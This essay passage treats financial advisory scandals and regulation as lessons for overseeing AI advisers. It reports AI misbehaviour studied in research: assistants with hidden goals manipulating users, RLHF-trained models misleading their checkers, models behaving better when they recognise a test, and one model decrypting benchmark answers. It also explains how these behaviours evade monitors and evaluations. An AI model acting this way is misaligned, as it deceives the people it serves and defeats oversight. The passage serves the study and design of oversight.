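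The objection is weaker for advice, because a client can understand what a recommendation would do without understanding how the adviser arrived at it. Mathematicians could state exactly what the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proved before anyone had fully understood the proof. Similarly, the pension trustees could know that a recommendation puts at most 4 percent of the fund at risk, and that they can leave within a month, even if they could not follow the system's reasoning. Someone other than the AI system would have to confirm both facts, for example from the contracts.

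For some recommendations, nobody will be able to say what the client might lose. In finance, the reasonable-basis part of Rule 2111 already covers this situation. It bars brokers who do not understand a product's risks from recommending it to anyone, however good the product may turn out to be. Applying that rule to AI would deprive clients of some excellent advice, and they would miss more of it as the systems improved.

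## Appoint a second adviser

A client who cannot judge a recommendation can pay somebody else to judge it, as Procter & Gamble could have paid a rival dealer. This only helps if the second adviser can follow the advice, does not profit from the same outcome as the first, and does not make the same mistakes. The client must also show the second adviser all the facts and be willing to drop the deal if that adviser objects.

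Before 2008, almost every buyer of a CDO had a credit rating as a second opinion. The rating agencies had the expertise to understand the products, but their interests conflicted with the buyers', and they relied on assumptions that nobody could test.

### Who paid for the ratings

A rating agency grades debts by how likely the borrower is to pay, from AAA for the safest down to C. Investors once paid for the grades. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the agencies switched in 1970 to charging the issuer, the party selling the debt. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that by 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating CDOs and similar products, compared with 32 percent from corporate bonds.

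The banks that put CDOs together could also test their deals before asking for a rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) explains that the agencies gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank usually knew the likely result in advance. The sale typically depended on getting a specified grade. If the agency and the bank could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one questionable deal, and that the banker then got the AAA ratings elsewhere.

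Griffin and Tang studied how one large rating agency, Standard & Poor's (S&P), acted under this pressure, using its data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. S&P's model calculated how much of each CDO could carry an AAA rating. Banks wanted this share to be large because investors accept less interest on AAA debt. S&P could depart from the model, and 84 percent of its adjustments increased the AAA share. The average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

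The adjustments were largest where the model was strictest. In the fifth of CDOs for which the model allowed the smallest AAA share, that share was 42.6 percent, but the agency granted 69.4 percent. On a $500 million CDO, the bank could therefore sell $347 million as AAA instead of $213 million. In the fifth for which the model allowed the largest share, the agency added almost nothing.

An experienced analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as a CDO manager's unusual skill or an insurer's guarantee. Griffin and Tang found that such factors did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, the opposite of what sound judgment should have produced. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own published default standards, the average AAA tranche would have received a BBB rating, near the bottom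 of the range that cautious investors may buy.

The president of S&P told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang largely accept this, since the SEC had reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Their evidence is statistical and cannot show what any analyst was thinking. It is still more useful to an overseer than the emails, because it shows that the departures from the model made the ratings worse, whatever the motive.

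### What a second rating added

Many CDO investors had second opinions from two rating agencies. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied 2,790 CDOs and found that most AAA debt rated by Moody's or S&P was rated by both. Investors accepted lower interest on debt with both ratings, but AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one.

Banks may have sought two ratings for different kinds of deals, so that comparison alone does not prove that the second rating did harm. But Griffin and colleagues also obtained both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together, differed by 57 percent. With assumptions so far apart, the agencies should often have approved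 AAA tranches of different sizes, but they almost always approved the same size.

The stricter agency apparently gave way. When Moody's model allowed an AAA share ten percent larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its own figure by about seven percent. Moody's also moved towards S&P, but by less. The agencies did not discuss ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other would accept. After the market collapsed, each agency made its heaviest downgrades to the CDOs that it had originally judged riskier than its competitor had.

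Investors therefore paid extra for agreement that came partly from the agencies adjusting towards each other. The disagreement would have been more useful to them, because a buyer who saw two experts differ by 57 percent on a crucial number would have known that neither could be very sure of it. An overseer who consults two advisers should collect each one's assumptions and conclusions in writing before either learns of the other's.

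### How a small error grows

Even agencies that followed their models exactly could have been badly wrong. Coval and colleagues start with two bonds, each of which has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A senior tranche pays $1 unless both bonds fail. If the failures are independent, the tranche fails 1 percent of the time. If the bonds always fail together, it fails 10 percent of the time. A rater who knows the default rate of every bond perfectly can therefore still be wrong about the tranche by a factor of ten. (The same arithmetic applies to two advisers who each overlook one bad recommendation in ten.)

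Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 CDOs, each with 100 bonds. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any that defaulted. The default correlation within each CDO was 0.2, and the CDOs were independent of one another. The junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, the middle tranche the next 6 percent, and the senior tranche the rest. They also pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it the same way. The table gives the ratings, without pluses and minuses, that the tranches would deserve if the assumptions were wrong.

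| | Assumptions correct | Default probability 7.5%, not 5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.6, not 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle tranche | BBB | B | CCC | B |
| CDO, senior tranche | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, middle tranche | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | C |

These errors do fairly little damage to the ordinary senior tranche. A default rate of 10 percent lowers its expected payment by only 0.01 percent, though its rating falls. At the same default rate, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared loses half of its expected payment.

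The reason is that pooling protects investors from bad luck in a few CDOs but not from an error about all of them. This tranche loses money only if the 40 pooled tranches lose more than 6 percent of their combined value. When the default rate is 5 percent, the pooled tranches lose less than 1 percent on average. Some lose more, but the others make up for them, so the combined loss almost never gets near 6 percent and the AAA rating seems reasonable. When the default rate is really 10 percent, the pooled tranches lose 8 or 9 percent on average. No other tranches make up for this because the mistake affects all 40, so the combined loss falls in the middle of the 6 to 12 percent band that this tranche has to absorb.

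Mortgage CDOs were often built like this. Many held middle tranches of earlier mortgage pools, and the share of CDOs backed by other such products rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. Lending to borrowers with poor credit was also so new that there was little history for estimating their default rates. An index of BBB mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from about 98 cents on the dollar to 5 cents by August 2008.

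A second rating agency could do little about an error of this kind. Coval and colleagues note that the big agencies all offered software based on versions of one statistical model. Griffin and colleagues describe Moody's main method for CDOs as a different one, but a different method does not help much when both agencies must guess the same unknown number. An adviser can, however, test the guess. Raising the assumed default rate from 5 to 7.5 percent would have lowered the supposedly safest securities to BBB, a result a buyer could have understood without understanding the model.

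### Abacus and the selector who was not alone

Some investors wanted an independent expert to choose the mortgages as well as an agency to rate them. The German bank IKB told Goldman Sachs in late 2006 that it was no longer comfortable buying CDOs without such an expert. Goldman Sachs hired ACA Management, a firm that had already put together 22 CDOs, as the expert for Abacus 2007-AC1, the CDO that a short-seller had helped to design.

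The SEC's complaint describes how the bonds were selected. The short-seller, the hedge fund Paulson & Co., had looked for mortgage bonds it expected to fail, and on 9 January 2007 Goldman Sachs sent ACA a list of 123. ACA accepted 55 and proposed 31 others. Paulson later struck out eight of the bonds ACA had recommended. An ACA employee who had already agreed to the list asked in an email why Paulson had removed all the bonds backed by Wells Fargo, a lender with a better reputation than most. The final portfolio had 90 bonds.

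ACA thought Paulson was going to invest in the riskiest layer of the CDO, which would have given Paulson a strong reason to want good mortgages. In fact, Paulson was buying insurance against their failure. The marketing booklet had 28 pages on ACA's business and expertise and did not mention Paulson. IKB bought $150 million of AAA notes and lost almost all of it within months, while Paulson made about $1 billion.

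Goldman Sachs (2010) replied that ACA had approved every bond independently and had every incentive to choose well, since its $951 million exposure was larger than anyone else's. The bank denied telling ACA that Paulson would be investing in the CDO. It also argued that investors lost money because the whole sector collapsed, not because of who had picked the bonds. The SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010) records that the bank settled for $550 million without admitting or denying the allegations, but acknowledged that it had been a mistake to say that ACA had selected the portfolio without also disclosing Paulson's role and interests.

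Goldman Sachs may well be right that a better selection would have failed too, but its point about ACA's exposure makes the case more worrying. Clients often hear that they should choose an adviser with money at risk, and ACA's parent company had insured $909 million of the CDO for about half a percent a year. That exposure did not protect anyone, because ACA was working from a list its opponent had written and misunderstood what the opponent wanted. A second adviser should know who else has influenced the options and what they stand to gain, and should be free to add options of its own. If one AI system shortlists five investments and a second picks the best of them, the second may do its job perfectly and still recommend a bad investment.

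### A representative whom the dealer did not choose

US regulators have since written an independent second adviser into the rules for swaps. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rule 17 CFR 23.450 applies to "special entities", which include states, cities, pension plans and endowments. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Adopts External Business Conduct Standards* explains that before dealing with such a client, a swap dealer must have a reasonable basis to believe that the client has a qualified independent representative.

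The representative must act in the client's best interests, disclose conflicts and know enough to evaluate the swap and its price. It must not have worked for the dealer in the past year or been recommended by the dealer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires a public body's outside representative to be subject to limits on political contributions, so that advisers cannot buy the appointment with donations. A private pension plan's representative must be a fiduciary.

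These conditions directly address the problem in the ratings market, where the seller chose and paid the second adviser. The rule does not cover ordinary companies, so it would not have helped P&G.

The weak point is that the dealer may base its reasonable belief on written statements from the client and the representative. Under CFTC guidance (reproduced by CustomsMobile), such statements can also satisfy the dealer's separate duty to recommend only suitable swaps. Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets a dealer avoid the duties of an adviser if the public body states in writing that it will rely on its own representative. The dealer must then give no opinion on whether the client should enter the swap and must disclose that it is not acting in the client's best interests.

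This is fair if the representative is good. But if a small town appoints someone who signs whatever the dealer sends, the paperwork releases the dealer from duties that would have protected the town. A public body can reduce this risk by asking its representative to write a valuation before seeing the dealer's, and by paying a fee that does not depend on the swap going ahead.

### Debate and consultancy

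Researchers on scalable oversight have compared two ways for AI systems to advise a less capable judge. In debate, two systems argue against each other, while in consultancy a single system argues for one answer, much as a salesperson does with a customer. In experiments up to 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but often made little difference when the judge could see everything.

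*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people who were not experts in the subject. Each chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read an exchange about it, and chose again. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. People who think supersonic airliners never existed are more likely to choose the false statement, and the researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. In a debate, each side wrote three contributions of up to 100 words.

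| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. People who heard a single consultant became more confident without becoming more accurate, which is dangerous for a client.

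The result is encouraging but modest, since judges who had read a debate did only a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start lower than the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the final nine-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than consultancy.

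An overseer can get more from a debate by considering how confident its readers are. People who had read a debate answered correctly 61 percent of the time, but those who were at least 75 percent confident were correct 74 percent of the time. A committee could act on a debate only when its members feel sure, and otherwise look for more evidence. Members should probably vote without discussing the debate first, because group discussion after the debate did not make people more accurate.

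AI judges gained less from reading debates. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, falling from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, and three small open models also declined. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges had little to learn because they already knew most of the facts. Some judges were also nearly as capable as the debaters, so the experiment may be weak evidence about judges who are far less capable. The statements were short factual claims that no outside expert had checked, and a real recommendation would involve many more steps.

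### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic is worth having. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with verifiable answers. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of the same model acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

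The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores poorly. The researchers also read samples of the transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
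|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | None | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | None | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critic, summarising what it had said instead.

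A second adviser helps only if it knows something the client does not and the client keeps thinking after hearing its opinion. Finance met neither condition. The buyers who accepted an AAA grade instead of doing their own analysis behaved much like gpt-oss-20B.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that giving judges two independent consultants on the programming problems did not have this effect. In the three successful pairings, a single critique gave the judge nearly all of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6 percent of verdicts. An overseer can therefore keep the procedure short by getting the recommendation, asking a capable critic to check it once, and then testing the critic's specific objections.

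The two conditions fit the results, but there were only five pairings and the successful ones were also the most capable, so the results could have other explanations. The gain also depended on the instructions. For the large Qwen models, it fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. The tasks had definite answers, so a judge could run an example through a program and see it fail, but nobody can test a 30-year pension plan that way. A critic may also sense that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

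### Wardens who watch the conversation

A critic normally comments on finished advice, but the client may already have decided by then. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI "warden" that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user. The warden cannot block anything, and the AI the user is talking to does not see the warnings.

In the experiment, 120 people used an AI assistant to help them hire a candidate, choose an investment fund, pick a business strategy and decide which files a programming agent could open. In half of the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee. The manipulative assistants achieved their hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The reduction was largest for the investment decision, at 45 percentage points,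 and smallest for hiring, where it could have been due to chance.

The warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant it watched. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with AI systems playing the users, and even weak wardens reduced manipulation considerably. It may be easier to notice that someone is pushing a customer towards one fund than to work out which fund is best. If so, a warden could remain useful after the adviser has become more capable than it in other respects.

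Wardens also raise false alarms. When the assistant was honest, users with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest interest in higher expected returns as a sign of manipulation and encouraged caution in users who were already too cautious.

Half of the assistants in the experiment were manipulative, which makes the warden look more useful than it would be if manipulation were rarer. If only one assistant in 20 were manipulative, the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions and spoil about 82 good ones in 1,000 conversations. By a simple count, it would do more good than harm only if at least one assistant in five were manipulative. This count slightly overstates the harm, because some of the spoiled decisions were harmless. For example, users who refused an honest agent access to a folder usually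 offered it the particular files it needed. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so a warden makes most sense where manipulation is likely or a bad decision would be very harmful, such as when an assistant earns commission on a large investment.

### Are two AI systems independent?

Two AI systems can serve the same interests. If a travel site runs both the booking assistant and the system that reviews it, the site may instruct both to favour the same airlines. The remedy is to let the client choose and pay the reviewer, as in the swap rule.

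A second adviser is less likely to catch errors that it shares with the first. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so models from different companies may make the same mistakes, as the rating agencies did with mortgages.

Carro and colleagues provide some evidence from panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before giving a final answer. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 percent, but made panels of seven copies slightly less accurate. Adding more judges made no reliable difference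 to either kind of panel.

This supports using different models, but the researchers did not directly measure shared errors. They planted the mistaken beliefs through the judges' instructions. The mixed panels also had varied personalities, which may explain some of the improvement.

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped even though it was a copy of the model whose work it was checking. Models that solved between 60 and 74 percent of the problems correctly judged between 76 and 91 percent of solutions. A system can therefore detect some of its own mistakes when its task changes from solving problems to checking solutions. When the critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution rather than found fault with a good one. An overseer who uses a copy of the adviser as critic should therefore give its objections much more weight than its approval.

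The overseer can measure how far a critic shares the adviser's errors. The test uses 200 wrong recommendations from past cases, 100 by the adviser and 100 of similar difficulty by other systems or people, and the critic reviews them all without being told who wrote them. If it approves 50 of the adviser's mistakes but only 15 of the others, it misses many of the same errors as the adviser, and the overseer should look for a different critic.

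## Test the adviser against known outcomes

An overseer can judge an adviser without following its reasoning, by comparing its past recommendations with what happened. But a good record can mislead if the adviser wrote it, if the failures that matter are too rare to have appeared in it, or if the adviser behaved better because it recognised a test.

### Gibson Greetings and the bank's own figures

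Gibson Greetings, a Cincinnati maker of greeting cards and wrapping paper, bought derivatives from Bankers Trust and relied on the bank to report how they were doing. In November 1991 Gibson used two plain swaps to turn $30 million of fixed-rate debt into variable-rate debt. *Untangling the derivatives mess* (Loomis, 1995) reports that Gibson closed them within eight months at a profit of $260,000, by the bank's calculation. By March 1994 the company had entered into 29 transactions and amendments, many of them highly leveraged. The bank had taken in $13 million in revenue from them, compared with Gibson's total profit of $20 million for 1993.

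The contracts were custom-made and did not trade in any market, so Gibson could not look up a price. The bank valued them with computer models that Gibson did not have. The SEC's *In the Matter of Gary S. Missner* (1996) describes how Missner, who marketed derivatives to Gibson, and a junior colleague gave the company values that greatly understated its losses. Twice, when Gibson asked for figures for its annual accounts, they supplied values that differed by more than 50 percent from those on the bank's books. The SEC found that Missner had acted knowingly and that his colleague had acted recklessly (*In the Matter of Mitchell A. Vazquez*, 1996). Both men settled without admitting or denying the findings.

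The bank recorded its traders' calls, including one on 23 February 1994 in which a managing director discussed Gibson's losses. Gibson believed it had lost $8.1 million, but the real figure was $14 million. The managing director proposed using movements in the market to "chip away at the differential". If Gibson lost another $1.3 million, they could report a loss of $2 million, and if it recovered a couple of million, they could report a recovery of half a million. Rates kept rising, and within about a week the bank had raised the reported loss to $17.5 million. Gibson then signed two more transactions, which capped its loss at $27.5 million and offered some chance of reducing it to $3 million. Gibson later sued. Loomis reports that after the bank found the recording, it let Gibson settle by paying $6.2 million. The bank also paid a $10 million fine to the SEC and the CFTC.

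Gibson's record would have been misleading even if the bank had been honest. The SEC's *In the Matter of Gibson Greetings, Inc* (1995) explains that in 1993 the company cashed out contracts that had gained value but never paid cash to end one that had lost. Instead, it moved each loss into a new or amended contract, to which the bank added its own profit and hedging costs. Suppose one contract has gained $1 million and another has lost $3 million. The client collects the $1 million and rolls the loss into a third contract, for which the dealer charges $300,000. The list of closed contracts contains only a $1 million profit, although the client is $2.3 million worse off.

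An overseer therefore needs marks, or current valuations, for contracts that are still open. Gibson did not obtain any at the end of the first three quarters of 1993, and the SEC held the company responsible for this despite the bank's fraud. Leslie Rahl, a risk consultant, told American Banker that regular marks could have prevented or reduced some of the worst losses of the period. She added that clients should be as suspicious of unexpected gains as of losses, because either can mean the client is taking too much risk.

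The Federal Reserve's agreement with Bankers Trust entitled clients with highly leveraged contracts to a daily valuation. Loomis points out that this also gives clients a rough guide to what the bank earned on the first day, which is the cost of leaving the contract on the second day if the market is quiet. But the bank's daily valuations can be as false as annual ones.

Margin payments make it expensive to give a false mark. Each day, the party whose position has lost value hands over cash or securities to cover the change. If Gibson's position had lost $2 million in a day and the bank had reported $1 million, the bank would have collected $1 million too little. If the bank had overstated the loss, Gibson would have had to pay too much, which would have given it a reason to dispute the figure. The two sides could still agree on a wrong value because the client could not tell it was wrong,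 so the third part of the remedy is a valuation by someone who did not sell the contract.

AI agents often report on their own work too. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete work and faked tests among the known kinds of misbehaviour that careless reviewers may miss. An overseer of an AI system that manages money should take the system's results from the custodian's statements, and count open positions as well as closed ones.

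### How many failures are too many?

Even with honest figures, an overseer has to decide how many failures a good adviser may have. In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, adopted a rule for this that applies to the models banks use to estimate their trading risk. Each day, the model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors count the exceptions, the days when the actual loss was larger, over 250 trading days (about a year).

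Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, and the supervisor normally takes no action. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong. Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times the model's estimate of risk. As a penalty, the multiplier rose to between 3.4 and 3.85 in the yellow zone and to 4 in the red.

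A sound model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but luck can produce more or fewer. If the chance of an exception on any day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the results for each zone gives the following probabilities.

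| True chance of an exception each day | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

About one sound model in nine leaves the green zone by bad luck. A model with a 2 percent exception rate, twice what it should be, still has a 44 percent chance of staying there. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, so reducing both requires more data. With 1,000 days and a limit of 14 exceptions, about 8 percent of sound models would fail and about 10 percent of models with a 2 percent rate would pass. Collecting that much data would take four years, and by then the bank would probably have changed the model.

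The test also ignores the size of the losses. If a model gives a limit of $10 million, a bank that loses $11 million on three days gets the same result as one that loses $500 million on three days. Trading days also aren't independent, because exceptions tend to cluster in a crisis. A model can stay green for years and then turn red within weeks, too late to protect anyone who relied on it.

### What a clean record is worth

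For many kinds of advice, even one failure would be a disaster. Suppose an adviser's recommendations fail disastrously once in 500 periods on average. The chance of getting through one period safely is 0.998, so about 61 percent of such advisers (0.998^250) would still have a perfect record after 250 periods.

The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)^n. An overseer who wants 95 percent confidence asks which value of p would make a clean record a one-in-20 event:

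(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

So after 250 clean cases, the overseer can rule out failure rates above about 1.2 percent, but not a rate of one in 100. It takes about 1,500 clean cases to rule out a rate above one in 500, and 30,000 to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. An adviser who makes one major recommendation a month would need 125 years to produce 1,500 cases.

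The bound assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the client will face next. In February 1994 the Federal Reserve raised its target for short-term interest rates for the first time since 1989. A dealer who had sold clients bets against such an increase for the previous three years could have had about 750 clean trading days. None of those days would have shown what happens to the clients when the Federal Reserve raises rates.

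### The figure for the regulator and the price for the borrower

Banks also use models to estimate the risk of their loans, and there the bank, as adviser, has a reason to report too little risk. Under rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own estimate of a borrower's chance of default to calculate how much capital it needed for the loan, and a lower estimate meant less capital. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the effects in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans at the same bank under the old and new rules.

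The estimates that banks gave their regulator were too low by between half a percentage point and one point. In a group of 1,000 loans, that means five to ten more defaults than the bank had predicted. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, although the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and had priced it in. (Regulators have since put fixed floors under the capital that such models can produce.)

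A regulator who compared the reported risk with the interest rate could have noticed the discrepancy before any borrower defaulted. An overseer can make a similar comparison with an AI system's advice. If the system's report to a bank's risk committee puts a borrower's chance of default at 1 percent but recommends a loan rate that makes sense only if the chance is 3 percent, the committee should ask why.

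### Clients who already know the answer

An overseer doesn't have to wait for outcomes if it can give the adviser a case with a known answer. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar did this with human advisers in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012). They trained people to pose as ordinary customers and sent them on 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area in 2008.

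The researchers gave each customer one of four portfolios. The first had a large share in a sector that had just done well, the second held too many shares in an employer's company, the third was a diversified mix of low-fee index funds, which follow the market, and the fourth was all in cash-like savings. Because the researchers had designed the portfolios, they knew what good advice would be for each customer, such as a warning about chasing recent returns for the first and few changes for the third.

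The advisers mostly failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often encouraged mistakes that would earn the advisers more. They supported clients who wanted to chase returns. They recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, in about half of the visits, and index funds in fewer than one in ten. They even told clients who already held low-fee, diversified portfolios to change them. The study covered only first meetings in a single city. Some advisers may have sincerely believed in active management, but their clients would pay the higher fees either way.

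This kind of test is expensive to run on human advisers, because an actor can visit only a few a week. An adviser would also notice the same customer coming back repeatedly. An overseer can test an AI system on 3,000 invented clients in an afternoon, starting each conversation afresh, and can change one fact at a time. If the system recommends fund A when the operator earns a commission on fund A, and fund B when the commission moves to fund B, the overseer has found a conflict of interest without reading the system's reasoning. If the system passed all 3,000 tests, the bound on its failure rate would be one in 1,000, at least for clients like those in the test.

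Old cases are less useful for testing forecasts. A system whose training data includes newspapers from 2009 may correctly say what happened to mortgage securities in 2008 by repeating what those newspapers reported. To test forecasts, the overseer needs questions about events after the training data ends, or about invented markets with different names and numbers.

### Testing the client and the adviser together

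Testing the adviser alone may not show how well clients will do, because they have to ask the right questions and act on the answers. Researchers on scalable oversight use a method called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the system to try to reach the right answer without help from the experts, who then mark the results. If the non-experts do well, their way of working with the system may also help on tasks that no expert can mark.

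Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question an unreliable AI assistant answered exam and reading questions better than the assistant alone or people without it.

A larger experiment in medicine had the opposite result. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain one each of ten medical scenarios for which doctors had agreed on the right answers. Given the full scenarios directly, the AI models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. Users often left out important symptoms, and often missed the right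 suggestion in the model's reply.

The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The gap is still a warning for anyone who buys an AI adviser because of its exam results. An overseer should test the system with the kind of people who will use it and score the decisions those people make.

Known answers can also reveal whether training has taught a system to please its judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the approval of people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The share of wrong answers that the checkers approved rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. An overseer who looked only at approval ratings would have concluded that the training had worked.

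Sandwiching needs experts who know the answer, so it cannot directly test advice that is beyond every expert. Overseers can get some answers that no expert has from machine-checked proofs, or by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. For advice on a pension plan or a town's borrowing, they have to assume that a method that worked on easier questions will keep working on harder ones. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production.

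### When the adviser recognises the test

The Boston advisers gave their usual advice because they thought the customers were real. AI systems can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

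There is evidence that recognising a test can change how an AI system behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

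In March 2026 Anthropic described a more direct problem in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. On only two of them, the model suspected it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers. Its score on those two questions did not measure its ability to do research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, also concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

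Suppose that an AI adviser gives bad advice in 2 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 percent of tests. In 1,000 tests, it will fail about four, all among the 200 it doesn't recognise. The overseer will estimate a failure rate of 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true rate. If the system recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the bad advice. The n in the 3/n bound should therefore count only the tests that the system doesn't recognise.

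Overseers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real clients' requests, changing the names and figures, and mixing them into ordinary work. They can also compare results on tests that look artificial with those on tests that look real, since a large difference would suggest that the system behaves better when it notices a test. Overseers can avoid the problem altogether by scoring a random sample of real advice once the outcomes are known, though any mistakes will already have harmed clients by then.

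### People who did not build the model

All of these tests need to be run by someone willing to report a bad result. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, described who this should be in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. These reviewers need an incentive to find faults, which they lack if their bonus depends on the model's launch. They also need the competence to follow the statistics and enough influence that managers can't ignore them.

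The 2011 guidance also explains why a model's users make poor critics of it. They tend to object when the model costs them money and to stay quiet when it favours them. They may also decide that a model is safe because its results have been good for the bank. A trading desk will soon complain about a model that overstates its risk, but has little reason to report one that understates it. An overseer who relies on users' complaints will therefore hear mostly about errors that hurt the users.

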